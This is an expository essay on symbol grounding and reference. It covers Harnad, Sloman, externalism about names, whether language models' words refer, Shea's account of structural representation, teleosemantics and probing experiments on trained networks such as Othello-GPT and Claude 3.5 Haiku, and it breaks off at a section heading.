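- *Iconic representations* are internal copies of what objects project onto the senses, such as the many shapes that a horse casts on the retina. By comparing them, a system can judge how alike two animals look. They do not tell it which animals are horses, because the shapes of horses blend into those of mules and donkeys.
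- *Categorical representations* come from detectors that keep only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever the system might confuse with them. Some detectors may be innate, but Harnad expected a system to learn most of them, perhaps with a neural network that adjusts its connections when someone corrects its answers. The system attaches a name, "horse", to the detector's output.
- *Symbolic representations* combine these names. If "horse" and "stripes" have detectors, the system can store "zebra = horse & stripes". Someone who had never seen a zebra could use this description to recognise one.

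In this way, a small stock of names with detectors could ground the rest of a language through definitions. Harnad distinguishes a causal link from meaning. An image in a camera does not mean the object in front of the lens, and a set of detectors with names attached is only an "inert taxonomy" until the system can combine the names into statements. He therefore also requires structure, built on top of the detectors.

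On Harnad's view, "hall" needs its own detector or a definition made of words that have detectors. Tethering differs in that the robot's tap detector also helps determine which symbol stands for the hall.

Harnad also has an answer to Searle's robot. A word's shape is arbitrary, but an icon's shape depends on the object that produced it. A digital camera's output also depends on the object, although it consists of numbers. This explains how a sensor's signal differs from a word, but not yet why the signal is about the horse rather than the pattern of light.

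### Concept empiricism

Sloman replied that symbol grounding revives *concept empiricism*, an old philosophical doctrine that a person can acquire a concept only by abstracting it from experienced instances or by defining it in terms of concepts that ultimately come from experience. Sloman thought Immanuel Kant had refuted this in 1781. Kant argued that nobody can have an experience without already having some concepts, so those concepts cannot have come from experience. For instance, to learn what a triangle is from examples, a child must first see triangles. That involves separating a figure from its background, grouping fragments into lines, and noticing that the lines are straight and enclose an area.

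This shows that learning cannot start from nothing. But Harnad allows for innate detectors, and he could count the machinery that finds edges and groups fragments as part of them. It is less clear whether this machinery is a set of *concepts*. Sloman asked whether a fly that escapes a swatter is using concepts, and suspected that our notion of a concept is too vague for a useful answer. Kant's objection therefore works against someone who thinks all the apparatus of perception comes from experience, but Harnad does not hold that view.

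Theoretical terms in science are a harder case for Harnad. Nobody has a detector that picks out electrons by how they look, so he would have to define "electron" in terms of observable things. Carnap's work on "soluble", which Sloman built on, suggests that scientists can often only partly connect a theoretical term to observation. Harnad could still insist on full definitions, but that would leave many scientific terms without grounding. Accepting partial connections would mean agreeing with Sloman that the surrounding theory supplies part of the meaning.

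Logical words are also a problem for this view. Sloman listed "not" among the concepts that experience of instances cannot explain, and Harnad's own definition of "zebra" as "horse" & "stripes" contains another. "Horse" and "stripes" have detectors, but "&" has none, and nothing in the world looks like it. It means "and" because the system applies "zebra" only to things that set off both detectors. Even Harnad's scheme therefore needs some symbols that get their meaning from how the system uses them.

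### Colour words without sight

Sloman argued against concept empiricism with the example of people blind from birth, who may understand most of what colour words mean through concepts of texture and warmth. He added that evolution may have given them some of the additional machinery for colour, though it never connects to their eyes.

Harnad can answer that the blind person's colour words are grounded through definitions. "Red" could be defined as the property that sighted people detect in ripe tomatoes and fresh blood, and the blind person has touched and tasted tomatoes. Harnad never required people to experience an instance of everything they can name, so the example refutes only the cruder view that nobody can understand "red" without seeing it.

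However, this answer conflicts with a test Harnad proposed. He wrote that a system's behaviour fixes the interpretation of its symbols if the system can discriminate, identify and describe the things they refer to. A blind person can describe colours but can't tell a red card from a green one. Harnad must either say that the person's colour words have no fixed meaning or accept that passing part of the test is enough. The second option seems more reasonable, and it makes grounding a matter of degree, as Sloman thinks meaning is.

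Sloman's example does not support the claim that structure could provide meaning without any causal contact, because someone blind from birth can still touch, hear and smell the world and talk to people who see it. The example shows that someone can have a concept without experiencing its instances, but it leaves open whether someone could have concepts without any experience at all.

### Errors and unicorns

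Christiansen and Chater (1993), in *Symbol Grounding*, argued that the grounding problem was the philosophers' old problem of reference under a new name, and that Harnad had inherited its difficulties. According to them, Harnad had objected that grounding is an empirical matter. They replied that an experiment might reveal what a particular internal state refers to, but only if we already know what it is for a state to refer to anything.

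One of the difficulties is error, which the slugs in the soft-drink machine already raised for Sloman. In Christiansen and Chater's example, someone takes a pattern of shadows at night for a person, and the internal state threatens to mean "person or pattern of shadows". They considered two ways out:

- *Only the learning period counts.* During training, a teacher ensures that the state responds to people and nothing else, so later responses to shadows are errors. But training includes a limited number of examples. "Person", "person or pattern of shadows" and "person not in camouflage" could all fit those examples. To find out which one the learner has acquired, we have to look at how it responds to new cases, and those are the cases in which it makes mistakes.
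- *Only good conditions count.* People are easy to recognise by day, so the state means "person" and the dark causes errors. But if the state meant "person or pattern of shadows", night would be the good time to detect what it stands for, and daylight would cause the errors. We can't say which conditions are good without first deciding what the state means.

The teacher in Harnad's account improves on bare correlation, because a correction gives the learner a standard that its own response can fail to meet. But no finite number of corrections settles what the standard is for every new case. The same problem affects any theory that equates a state's meaning with what it correlates with.

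The other difficulty concerns things that do not exist. Harnad invented the "peekaboo unicorn", a horned horse that disappears whenever anyone looks at it or measures it. No detector could respond to one, so its name needs a definition made of words such as "horse", "horn" and "vanish". Christiansen and Chater argued that this solution commits Harnad to definitions for every word. Otherwise, any meaningful word without a definition would have to refer to something real, and we could discover what exists just by finding out which words lack definitions, which they thought absurd. They added that psychologists had largely given up the idea that everyday concepts have definitions. Their argument leaves room for Sloman's alternative, in which a set of statements limits what "unicorn" could mean without defining it.

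### Reference through history

Harnad's causal links run through each system's own senses. Other philosophers held that a person can refer to something by belonging to a community already in contact with it. On this view, called *externalism*, what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke applied it to names. Somebody names a baby, other people learn the name and pass it on, and a chain of use leads from each later speaker back to the person who received the name. In *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024), Baggio and Murphy say this chain guarantees that "Peano" refers to Peano.

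Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, discuss a student called Lucy who first hears of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano when she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel in fact proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel.

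This counts against two of the views discussed so far. Lucy refers to Peano even though she has no detector for him and no correct description of him to use as a definition. And if a name referred to whatever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, her word "Peano" would refer to Gödel. Sloman could answer that Lucy also believes that Peano is the man whom the website calls "Peano", and that this belief fits the right man. But this belief picks him out by describing the chain, so the reference still depends on the history of the name.

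Kripke added the condition that people who learn a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not refer to the emperor when calling the animal. The condition seems unproblematic for people, but it becomes important when the speaker is a machine.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) extended externalism to machines by removing from it the features they thought applied only to human speakers. They imagine a bank that rejects a mortgage application because a neural network called SmartCredit gave the applicant a score of 550. The bank can show the applicant the network's ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 weighted connections, but these don't explain what makes the number an assessment of her credit. The network began as a general program, and different training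 data could have made it assess political affiliation or favourite films instead. Cappelen and Dever hold that 550 is a credit score because of the network's causal history. SmartCredit's designers trained it on millions of past applicants, adjusting its weights until its scores approached those of human assessors.

They propose that a system can use a name to denote the main causal source of the relevant information in its training data. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so there may be no main source. If the main source is a famous boxer, the proposal implies that a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. SmartCredit raises a similar question. Its training scores came from assessors, so 550 could stand for how creditworthy the applicant is or for how an assessor would have rated her.

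### The octopus

Large language models made the dispute more pressing. These are neural networks trained on enormous quantities of writing to predict the next token, a fragment of text. They represent tokens as vectors, or long lists of numbers. A model trained only on text resembles P2, Sloman's program with a terminal but no camera, except that the model was not built with P2's machinery for seeing and handling things.

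In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no system could learn meaning from the form of language alone. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to manage small talk. But if the other islander were being attacked by a bear and asked how to fight it off with sticks, the octopus would have no useful answer, because it had never connected the word "stick" with sticks.

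That prediction has not held up for language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) notes that models often gave plausible answers to questions of this kind. Gubelmann argues that the octopus could too, without ever encountering a stick, if it also listened to two other islanders who were experts on fighting bears and talked about nothing else. So the octopus in Bender and Koller's example fails because it lacks relevant text, and the example does not show a limit on what text can teach. It is still an open question whether the successful octopus refers to sticks when it sends the word "stick".

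Gubelmann thinks this question rests on a mistaken picture of language, in which words get their meaning from a mapping onto things. He prefers the view that meaning comes from social norms about correct and incorrect use, which leaves no further link to look for. He adds that the grounding problem would return if we treated a model's vectors as an inner language in which it thinks, and argues that we should not. This reply covers the words that a chatbot prints, but it does not help with the cleaning robot, which stores sentences in an internal notation.

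### Do language models inherit reference?

Externalists reply to Bender and Koller that the octopus received more than form, because the words in its input already had a history of use. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, make this argument about the text from which language models learn. People have long used "Peano" to refer to Peano, and a model that picks up the word from their writing may refer to him as a person can, even if it knows little about him. An ant that happened to trace the same letters in the sand would refer to nobody, because its trail has no such history.

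Ostertag (2025) replies in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history does not generally explain what it refers to. In the standard example, "water" refers to H2O and not to an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes the same. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute this to H2O's role in the word's history, but Ostertag rejects that explanation.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use Kripke's condition to challenge the inheritance argument. They hold that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so what she meant by "bat" depends on her intention and not on how others understood her. The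 intention need not be conscious. It is enough that her concept of the animal, rather than of the sports equipment, caused her to speak.

They argue that a language model has nothing to play this role. It converts "bat" into the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, and it learns only which tokens tend to follow which. Its output can seem meaningful because readers pretend that a competent speaker produced it. They call the result "ersatz" meaning and accept that people can gain real knowledge from it.

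The claim about vectors is only partly right. "Bat" starts out as the same vector in every sentence, but a model then adjusts the vector using the surrounding words. By the later stages of processing, "bat" has different representations in a sentence about a cave and a sentence about a cricket pitch. This difference can affect what the model writes next, much as Sita's concept affected what she said. That removes one of the reasons given for saying that a model cannot have an intention, though it does not prove that the model has one.

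Another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments is harder to answer. Imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English and produces exactly the same texts, but whose words mean completely different things. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. So what the words mean makes no difference to the model's internal states unless it affects how people arrange the words. They use this case against the suggestion that a model preserves meaning as a photocopier does. Externalists can accept the case, because on their view two identical models may refer to different things if their training texts have different histories. It is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks reference depends on the model's internal organisation.

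Mandelkern and Linzen reply that if an intention is necessary, it must be a very undemanding one, such as a general intention to take part in a linguistic community. They admit they have no clear argument that models can have such an intention, but they see none that models cannot. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much must happen inside a speaker for it to count as continuing a chain rather than merely repeating a sound.

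### Vectors and profiles

Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a paper published in its final form in 2026, examine the vectors inside the model rather than the printed words. They note that researchers use "grounding" for several relations, including links between words and sensory images and links between words. Only one of these, which they call *referential* grounding, connects a representation to something in the world. They argue that Harnad's solution does not provide it, because linking "horse" to a stored image connects one representation to another and does not explain what makes the image about horses.

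Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two conditions for reference. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long, indirect chain, and training or evolution must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system. They think text can meet the first condition because people who live in the world write it. For the second, they rely mainly on *fine-tuning*, a later stage of training in which developers reward qualities such as accuracy. The accuracy of an answer about Paris depends on the city itself, so this training favours states that carry information about it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

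On this account, a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A model that receives images might learn only patterns among pixels, and a language model doesn't gain new powers of reference just because engineers use it to translate commands for a robot. Grounding depends on whether training selected the model's states for carrying information about the things it sees or moves. The history of training therefore provides much of the grounding that Harnad attributed to the senses.

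Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models can inherit reference from human language, but finds the idea that words "hook onto" objects too simple. Because we cannot look inside other people to check what their words are attached to, we judge that someone is referring to Paris by whether they can answer questions about it, distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and return to the subject later. Rhee calls this organised set of descriptions, memories, inferences and uses a *referential profile*. Human profiles also include perception and feeling, whereas a model has only the traces of human practice in language, which training spreads across its weights and activations. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference, but not the human kind.

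Profiles fill a gap in externalism. A causal chain from Peano to a chatbot explains how the name could refer to him, but not how the chatbot avoids confusing him with Gödel. Using profiles to explain this brings some of Sloman's structure back into the account. However, in the imaginary community whose texts match English exactly, a model would have the same profiles for different things, so its connection to people who use the words must still determine what the words refer to.

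### Systems that see and act

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that the octopus could only pick up signals from a cable, whereas many newer models take in images and sound, run programs and operate software. A model that deletes a file and then cannot open it receives feedback on its use of "file" and "delete". It can also access the file directly, as the computer in Sloman's simplest examples can access a memory location, so for words like these the machine now has contact with what it is talking about.

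Van Duijn and colleagues note that this feedback reaches the model mostly as text, and that it changes the model's weights only if developers use records of such actions for further training. They knew of no experiment on whether acting in this way alters a model's internal representations. Searle could also object that an error message is just more symbols, like the slips of paper passed into his Chinese room.

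Robots that learn perception and action together are closer to what Harnad wanted. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Google's Gemini Robotics and the models of the company Physical Intelligence, which learn from combinations of images, language, and the robot's posture and movements. Training preserves some of the models' internal states because those states help the robot act successfully. Some systems combine a language model with memory, search and other tools. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether the model in such a system refers to a file or only the whole system does.

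## The view that use and function pick out the right correspondence

Coelho Mollo and Millière held that an internal state refers to something only if training or evolution selected the state for carrying information about that thing. This is one version of the broader view that what a state is about depends on what the system uses it for. People who hold this view usually start from the fact that correspondences are easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that if any relation may count, a structure corresponds to every collection with the same number of members. The robot's three names therefore match the three rooms, the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and any three teaspoons. An isomorphism also holds in both directions, so it doesn't determine which of the two structures represents the other.

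Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, remarks that under some mapping the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India. The Survey of India was still a great achievement, because the surveyors produced sheets of paper on which an easily seen relation, distance on the page, matched a relation that mattered to the colonial government, distance on the ground.

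### Reasoning with a stand-in

*Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, a 1991 paper by the philosopher Chris Swoyer, examines how people reason about one thing by working on another that mirrors it. Someone who wants to know whether two planks will reach across a stream can measure them, add the numbers and compare the sum with the stream's width. This works because adding the numbers mirrors laying the planks end to end. Swoyer's account explains why a correspondence is useful to someone who already knows what the numbers stand for, but a machine's states need something else to determine what they stand for.

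Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie (2004) hoped that the correspondence itself could determine what an internal state represents. They required a *second-order* resemblance, in which relations among the internal states mirror relations among the things represented, so a brain state does not have to be red to represent something red. The heights of the mercury in a thermometer resemble temperatures in this way, since a greater height goes with a higher temperature. But we could equally match greater mercury heights to older pupils in a school, so the resemblance does not explain why the thermometer represents temperature.

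Robert Cummins accepted in 1996 that a structure represents whatever it is isomorphic to. He explained error by separating what a structure represents from its *target*, the thing a system applies it to on a particular occasion. His best-known example is a driverless car, which Shea analyses in detail. As the car rolls forward, cog wheels on its rear axle pull a card through the car. A pin sits in a winding slot in the card and steers the wheels as it moves left or right. The car cannot detect the walls of its track. If the slot's bends match the track's and the car starts at the right point, it reaches the end without hitting anything.

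The card would match any other track of the same shape, but it is steering the car through this one. The car also depends on the match. If a sensor continuously measured the car's position and set the pin accordingly, the pin would still be in the right place, but the car would no longer rely on distances along the card.

### Shea's conditions

*Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, an earlier paper of Shea's, already contained the main idea, that an isomorphism must be used, and hence usable, before it can contribute to content. The book makes this exact. Take a system S with internal states v₁, v₂ and so on, which Shea calls *vehicles*, and a relation V among them. In the world there are things x₁, x₂ and so on, and a relation H among those. He then defines three increasingly demanding conditions:

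1. There is a *structural correspondence* if some function f maps the vehicles onto the things so that, for every pair, V(vᵢ, vⱼ) holds if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)) holds.
2. The correspondence is *exploitable* if processing in S is systematically sensitive to V, and if H and the things it relates are significant for S.
3. The correspondence is *exploited* if it is exploitable and plays an unmediated part in explaining how S performs its task functions, by means of an algorithm that the vehicles and V implement.

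When all three conditions hold, V(vᵢ, vⱼ) represents that H holds between the corresponding things. The first condition is slightly looser than isomorphism, because two vehicles may map to the same thing. "Unmediated" excludes a correspondence that helps explain success only because it accompanies another that explains it directly.

A *task function* is an outcome that the system produces robustly, from different starting points and despite disturbances. Natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to the system's own survival must also have stabilised the outcome, or a designer must have intended it. Things are significant for the system if they matter to these outcomes.

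Shea also requires that the relation V between vehicles exist independently of how later processes respond to them. Suppose a program looks up each symbol in a table and carries out the action listed there. We could call two symbols "related" whenever they lead to similar actions, but the program responds to each symbol separately and does not use that relation.

Vervet monkeys' alarm calls show what the second condition excludes. The monkeys have one call for eagles, one for leopards and one for snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can define a relation among the calls that matches "higher than". But a monkey that hears the eagle call relies on the correlation between that call and eagles. It does not compare the call with the other two, so the calls carry no message about height.

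### The rat's map

Shea's main example of an exploited correspondence is a rat finding its way to food. Neuroscientists have found cells in the rat's hippocampus, called *place cells*, that each fire when the rat is in a particular location. One fires in the top right corner of a square arena, another halfway down the left side, and so on. The cells are not laid out in the brain like the places in the arena, so their positions do not form a map. Shea finds the map in a different relation and describes its use roughly as follows:

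1. As the rat explores, cells for neighbouring places fire one after another, and the connections between them grow stronger. Activity in one cell then tends to activate the next. This *co-activation* is the internal relation V.
2. When the rat rests, the cells fire in sequences that match routes it has taken. Before it sets off, they also fire in sequences that match the route it is about to take, often towards a place where there is food.
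3. If several sequences lead to the food, the rat follows the one that takes the least time to run through. Quick co-activation serves as a proxy for closeness in the arena, which is the external relation H.
4. The rat arrives and eats, and the reward strengthens its tendency to go there. Reaching the food has become a task function.

Step 3 is partly an assumption. If it is correct, the conditions for use exclude many rival correspondences but leave some others:

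| Rival reading | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The cells stand for numbers, and co-activation for a relation among numbers | excluded | numbers do not feed rats |
| The cells' positions in the brain are what represents distance | excluded | later processing does not depend on where a cell lies |
| Co-activation stands for differences in brightness between places | excluded, even if it fits better | brightness explains the rat's success only if it goes along with distance |
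| Co-activation stands only for "near" or "far" | less likely | more exact distances explain more of the rat's success |
| Co-activation stands for absolute or for relative distances | both survive | either could explain the choice of route |
| Co-activation stands for distance on one of several slightly different scales | several survive | they explain the choice about equally well |

Co-activation alone also could not show which corner of the square arena a cell stands for, because rotating a square by a quarter turn, or reflecting it, preserves every distance within it. As the rat moves about, each cell's firing correlates with the rat's location, and these correlations settle which corner the cell stands for. In Sloman's terms, they tether the map. Shea describes how a cell could join the map without responding to any location itself. Its co-activation with the other cells would determine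 which place it stood for, much as the robot's stored sentences help determine which name stands for the hall, where there is no tap to detect.

Shea suggests identifying the correspondence a system exploits by asking which one would most improve the system's performance if it became more accurate. In one experiment, people learned to turn a drawing of a bird into a target drawing by adjusting the lengths of its neck and legs. Brain scans showed that the more similar two birds were in both lengths taken together, the closer the patterns of activity they produced. Tracking both lengths more accurately would help with the task more than tracking leg length alone more accurately, and tracking the size of the picture more accurately would hardly help at all. The correspondence with similarity in both lengths is therefore the best candidate.

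It is less certain whether the rat's brain works like this. Camp (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea*, described three mechanisms that could all choose the shortest route. One stores a list of pairs of neighbouring places, joins pairs into routes and counts the steps. Another replays whole sequences and compares how long they take. In the third, activity spreads from the starting cell through the entire array until it reaches the goal, then dies away everywhere except along the connecting route. The list of pairs is more like the cleaning robot's stored sentences about doors than like a map.

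In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a reply to critics with the same title as the book, Shea (2021) agreed that co-activation would not represent distance in the list mechanism. He held that it would in the other two, though he thought only the spreading mechanism should be called a map. He also granted that the evidence that rats navigate by these sequences was not yet conclusive. The example therefore shows how use could select a correspondence, but the experiments have not fully established that it does so in rats.

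### Structural representations and detectors

Many philosophers hoped that correspondences that a system exploits would separate real representations from detectors such as thermostats. Morgan (2014), in *Representations gone mental*, argued that they do not, and that structural representations occur even in plants. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, thinks the disagreement is partly verbal, because the two sides mean different things by "using" a structure.

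His example is a cell in a cricket's ear that fires when a hunting bat emits ultrasound. Suppose the cell fires 50 times as fast when it is on as when it is off, and the ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise. The relation between the two firing rates then corresponds to the relation between the two sounds, and the cricket survives because the cell is on at the right times. If a useful correspondence of this kind is enough for structural representation, a simple detector is a structural representation.

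Now suppose someone injects a drug that makes the cell fire 100 times as fast when it is on, but still only when there is ultrasound. The relation between the two firing rates has changed, yet the cricket escapes as often as before. It uses the two states but not the relation between them. Artiga considers progressively stricter definitions and describes a mechanism that meets each of them:

- *The system must use the relation between its states.* A bee that has learned to associate yellow with nectar passes, because the strength of the learned connection should match a lasting link between the colour and the food. If a child paints the garden flowers pink, the bees that learn to look for pink do badly once the paint is gone.
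- *Some component must also respond to that relation.* According to one hypothesis, cells for "yellow" and "round" fire in step when a single object has both properties, and other cells detect the timing.
- *The system must also perform several mathematical operations on its states.* Some insects store a snapshot of the view from a feeding place and return there by reducing the difference between the snapshot and what they see now.

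Artiga concludes that defenders of structural representation face a dilemma. A broad definition counts very simple mechanisms as representations. If a narrow definition excludes them, the added requirements may provide the explanation, and the mechanisms that meet them may have little else in common. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single boundary around genuine representation. It matters less for deciding what a particular state is about, since his test of changing a relation and seeing how performance changes works wherever we draw that boundary.

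### Error and history

A failure of correspondence is not in itself a mistake. If the robot's plan shows the tap in the wrong room, the plan still matches some other possible flat perfectly. To call it wrong, we need a reason to say that it is *supposed* to match the actual flat.

Dan Ryder argues that the right correspondence depends on how a representation came about. In *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, he imagines a machine that takes in an object through a door, makes a mould of it, shrinks the mould and casts a small plastic copy. If a brown hat goes in, the copy represents that hat because the hat was its template. The copy represents the hat's shape but not its colour, because the designers built the machine to copy only shapes, so a white copy does not misrepresent the hat's colour. If the machine malfunctions and produces a blob that happens to look like Elvis, the blob does not represent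 him.

Ryder proposes that the cerebral cortex is a model-building machine that evolved to copy regularities in the world. It resembles an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system. If we turn the gears until Earth reaches its position two months from now, we can read off where Venus will be then.

Theories that explain content through such purposes are called *teleosemantic*. Their standard test case is a simplified frog. A cell in the frog's retina fires when a small dark thing moves past a certain spot, and the frog's tongue shoots out to that spot. The thing is usually a fly, but a pellet on a wire also works. Philosophers have drawn different conclusions about what the cell's activity means:

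- *A small dark thing is there.* Karen Neander ties content to what an animal can discriminate. If the frog snaps at a pellet, nothing in its detector has broken, so she does not count the cell's response as an error.
- *Food is there.* Ruth Millikan looks for the condition that explains how acting on the signal helped the frog's ancestors to survive and reproduce. Catching pellets would not have helped them.
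- *A fly is there.* Shea adds that the frog has other states for catching other kinds of prey, so "food" would miss the difference between them.

Jerry Fodor objected that if all the small dark things around the ancestral frogs were flies, natural selection would favour snapping at flies and snapping at small dark things equally. Shea replied that selection is a causal process, and that frogs survived because what they swallowed was nutritious, not because it was small and dark. But a fly's size and darkness help to explain how the frog noticed it. Neander relied on research into how toads recognise prey, whereas Shea wants to explain why snapping succeeds or fails. They disagree about what the frog represents largely because they want content to explain different things.

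Even on Shea's account, the frog's history does not determine whether its cell represents the biological category "fly" or the ecological category "flying nutritious object". Shea accepts this because he sees no reason to expect the cell to represent a distinction the frog has no use for. Sloman also thought that some indeterminacy remains, and the frog example shows that adding an animal's evolutionary history does not remove it.

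### Whether the past matters

Sloman and the philosopher R. A. Young both rejected the appeal to history altogether. In Sloman's view, what matters is how a system uses its internal states now. His example was a deer formed by chance, but the usual example is Donald Davidson's *Swampman*, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man that appears when lightning strikes a swamp. If content requires a history of selection or learning, Swampman at first has no thoughts about anything, which many people find absurd.

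Ryder compares Swampman's inner model of Davidson's house to a rock that happens to have the same layout as the house. Someone could use the rock to work out where the rooms are, but its accuracy would be a fluke. He allows that we could assign Swampman's states a "pragmatic" content, based on what they fit and how Swampman applies them, to explain why Swampman opens a door. However, if a structure fit elms and beeches equally well, nothing in Swampman would determine which of them it misrepresented.

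Shea argues that without history there is no such thing as failure for a simple system. Imagine a device, Catcher, that formed by chance and reliably catches moving objects. Another, Misser, reliably reaches slightly to one side, so that objects glance off the edge of its hand. If success is just whatever a device reliably does, Misser succeeds when it misses and fails when it catches. Now suppose an accident changes Catcher so that it behaves like Misser. We would like to say that it has started to make mistakes, but that seems right only if its earlier catches set the standard, for example because they benefited it.

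The argument is convincing for devices this simple, but Sloman was mainly interested in machines that monitor themselves. The cleaning robot predicts a tap, checks for one and corrects its plan if there is none. Because of how it works now, a mismatch counts as an error regardless of who built the robot or when. A defender of the historical view can still ask why the stored prediction is about a tap. Self-correction does not fully answer that, but it does give the robot a standard of error that Catcher lacks.

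The two views may differ little in practice. Shea allows very recent history to give a system functions, so a system formed by chance would acquire them soon after it began to learn from its surroundings. Ordinary robots also have designers, and Shea counts the designers' intentions as part of a robot's history. Sloman would say that those intentions determine only what the designers mean by the robot's symbols.

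Some researchers build history into the definition of grounding. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, replace the question of whether a system is grounded with a profile of separate tests. For a robot told to pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl, they ask whether:

- the mechanisms that link words to things are inside the robot, and whether it acquired them by learning or evolution
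- single words such as "red" keep their intended meanings
- the whole command receives the right meaning, and success at such tasks shaped the states responsible
- small disturbances, such as a typing error or a change in the light, produce only small changes in meaning
- the robot can understand new combinations of familiar words

Tarski-style semantics fully satisfies the combination test, because its rules determine the value of every complex expression from the values of its parts. But it fails the historical test, because an analyst supplies the assignments from outside and nothing selected them for their success. McDermott had already made much the same point about the interpretation coming from outside. Quigley and Maynard find that text-only language models match intended meanings fairly well on linguistic tasks, but that success at tasks in the world has not shaped the models' states.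 These verdicts do not count against Sloman, who would reject the historical test. They conflict with Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that rewarding accurate answers can already select states for carrying information about the world.

### Testing for use in trained networks

Neuroscientists can rarely change how a rat's place cells activate one another without changing anything else, but researchers can directly alter an internal state of an artificial network and observe what the network does next.

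In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer network called Othello-GPT on about 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. In this board game, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network received only lists of moves, such as "C4", without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict a legal next move. After training, its top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training.

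To look for an internal representation of the board, the researchers trained *probes*, small separate networks that predict from the main network's activations whether each square is black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 percent of the time, whereas probes of a network with random weights were wrong about a quarter of the time. A probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The researchers therefore altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case with the alteration and 2.68 without it. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce. The later layers evidently used the board state to predict moves.

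Later work showed which correspondence the models were using. Simple *linear* probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, had been wrong on about a fifth of the squares when trained to distinguish black from white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, 2023) reports over 99 percent accuracy for linear probes trained to distinguish "mine" from "theirs", relative to the player about to move. This fits the task, because the test for a legal move is the same for both players once the discs are sorted in this way.

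Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained such networks further to reproduce the whole board. When a network got a board wrong, the wrong board often allowed the same next moves as the right one. We would expect this if content is only as detailed as the task requires. The task does not single out a physical board either, since a program generated the games without using one. Like Sloman's axioms for chess, the network's states fit any process with the same pattern of positions and moves.

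Othello-GPT's board state also does not meet Shea's definition of a structural representation, at least on this evidence. Changing one square at a time shows that the network uses the state of each square. To find legal moves, it must also take account of which squares are adjacent, but that information could be stored in its fixed weights rather than represented by a relation among the square states. Shea makes a similar distinction between a step in a computation and a representation that the system can compute with.

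A 2025 experiment comes closer to what he requires. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. One set of internal states tracks how many characters the current line contains, and another tracks the maximum width. Each set forms a curve on which neighbouring numbers lie close together. Some components of the model align the two curves in a way that reveals when the count is approaching the limit. Changing the count states changed the model's predictions about line breaks. Here a later process responds to a relation between two internal states, and that relation matches one between the lengths they stand for.

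In this case the model's subject matter is the text itself, which it receives directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, tested an internal state about something outside the text. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the same model activated internal features for Texas and answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore using the features as an intermediate step, not just a memorised link between "Dallas" and "Austin". But the features could stand for either Texas or the word "Texas" and the words that usually accompany it, since the replacement would produce "Sacramento" in both cases. Shea's conditions favour the first reading only if the model's task is to give true answers about the world. If its task is to continue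 text as people would, the second reading explains its success more directly.

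## The view that neither structure nor causation can settle reference

The model's features for Texas had two sensible readings, the state and the word. Max Newman, W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that readings nobody would seriously consider can fit the facts equally well. They were writing about physics and human language, but the mathematics they used applies to any system of symbols, including a robot's. If we change what the names stand for and adjust what the predicates apply to so that it matches, every sentence keeps its truth value.

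### Newman's objection

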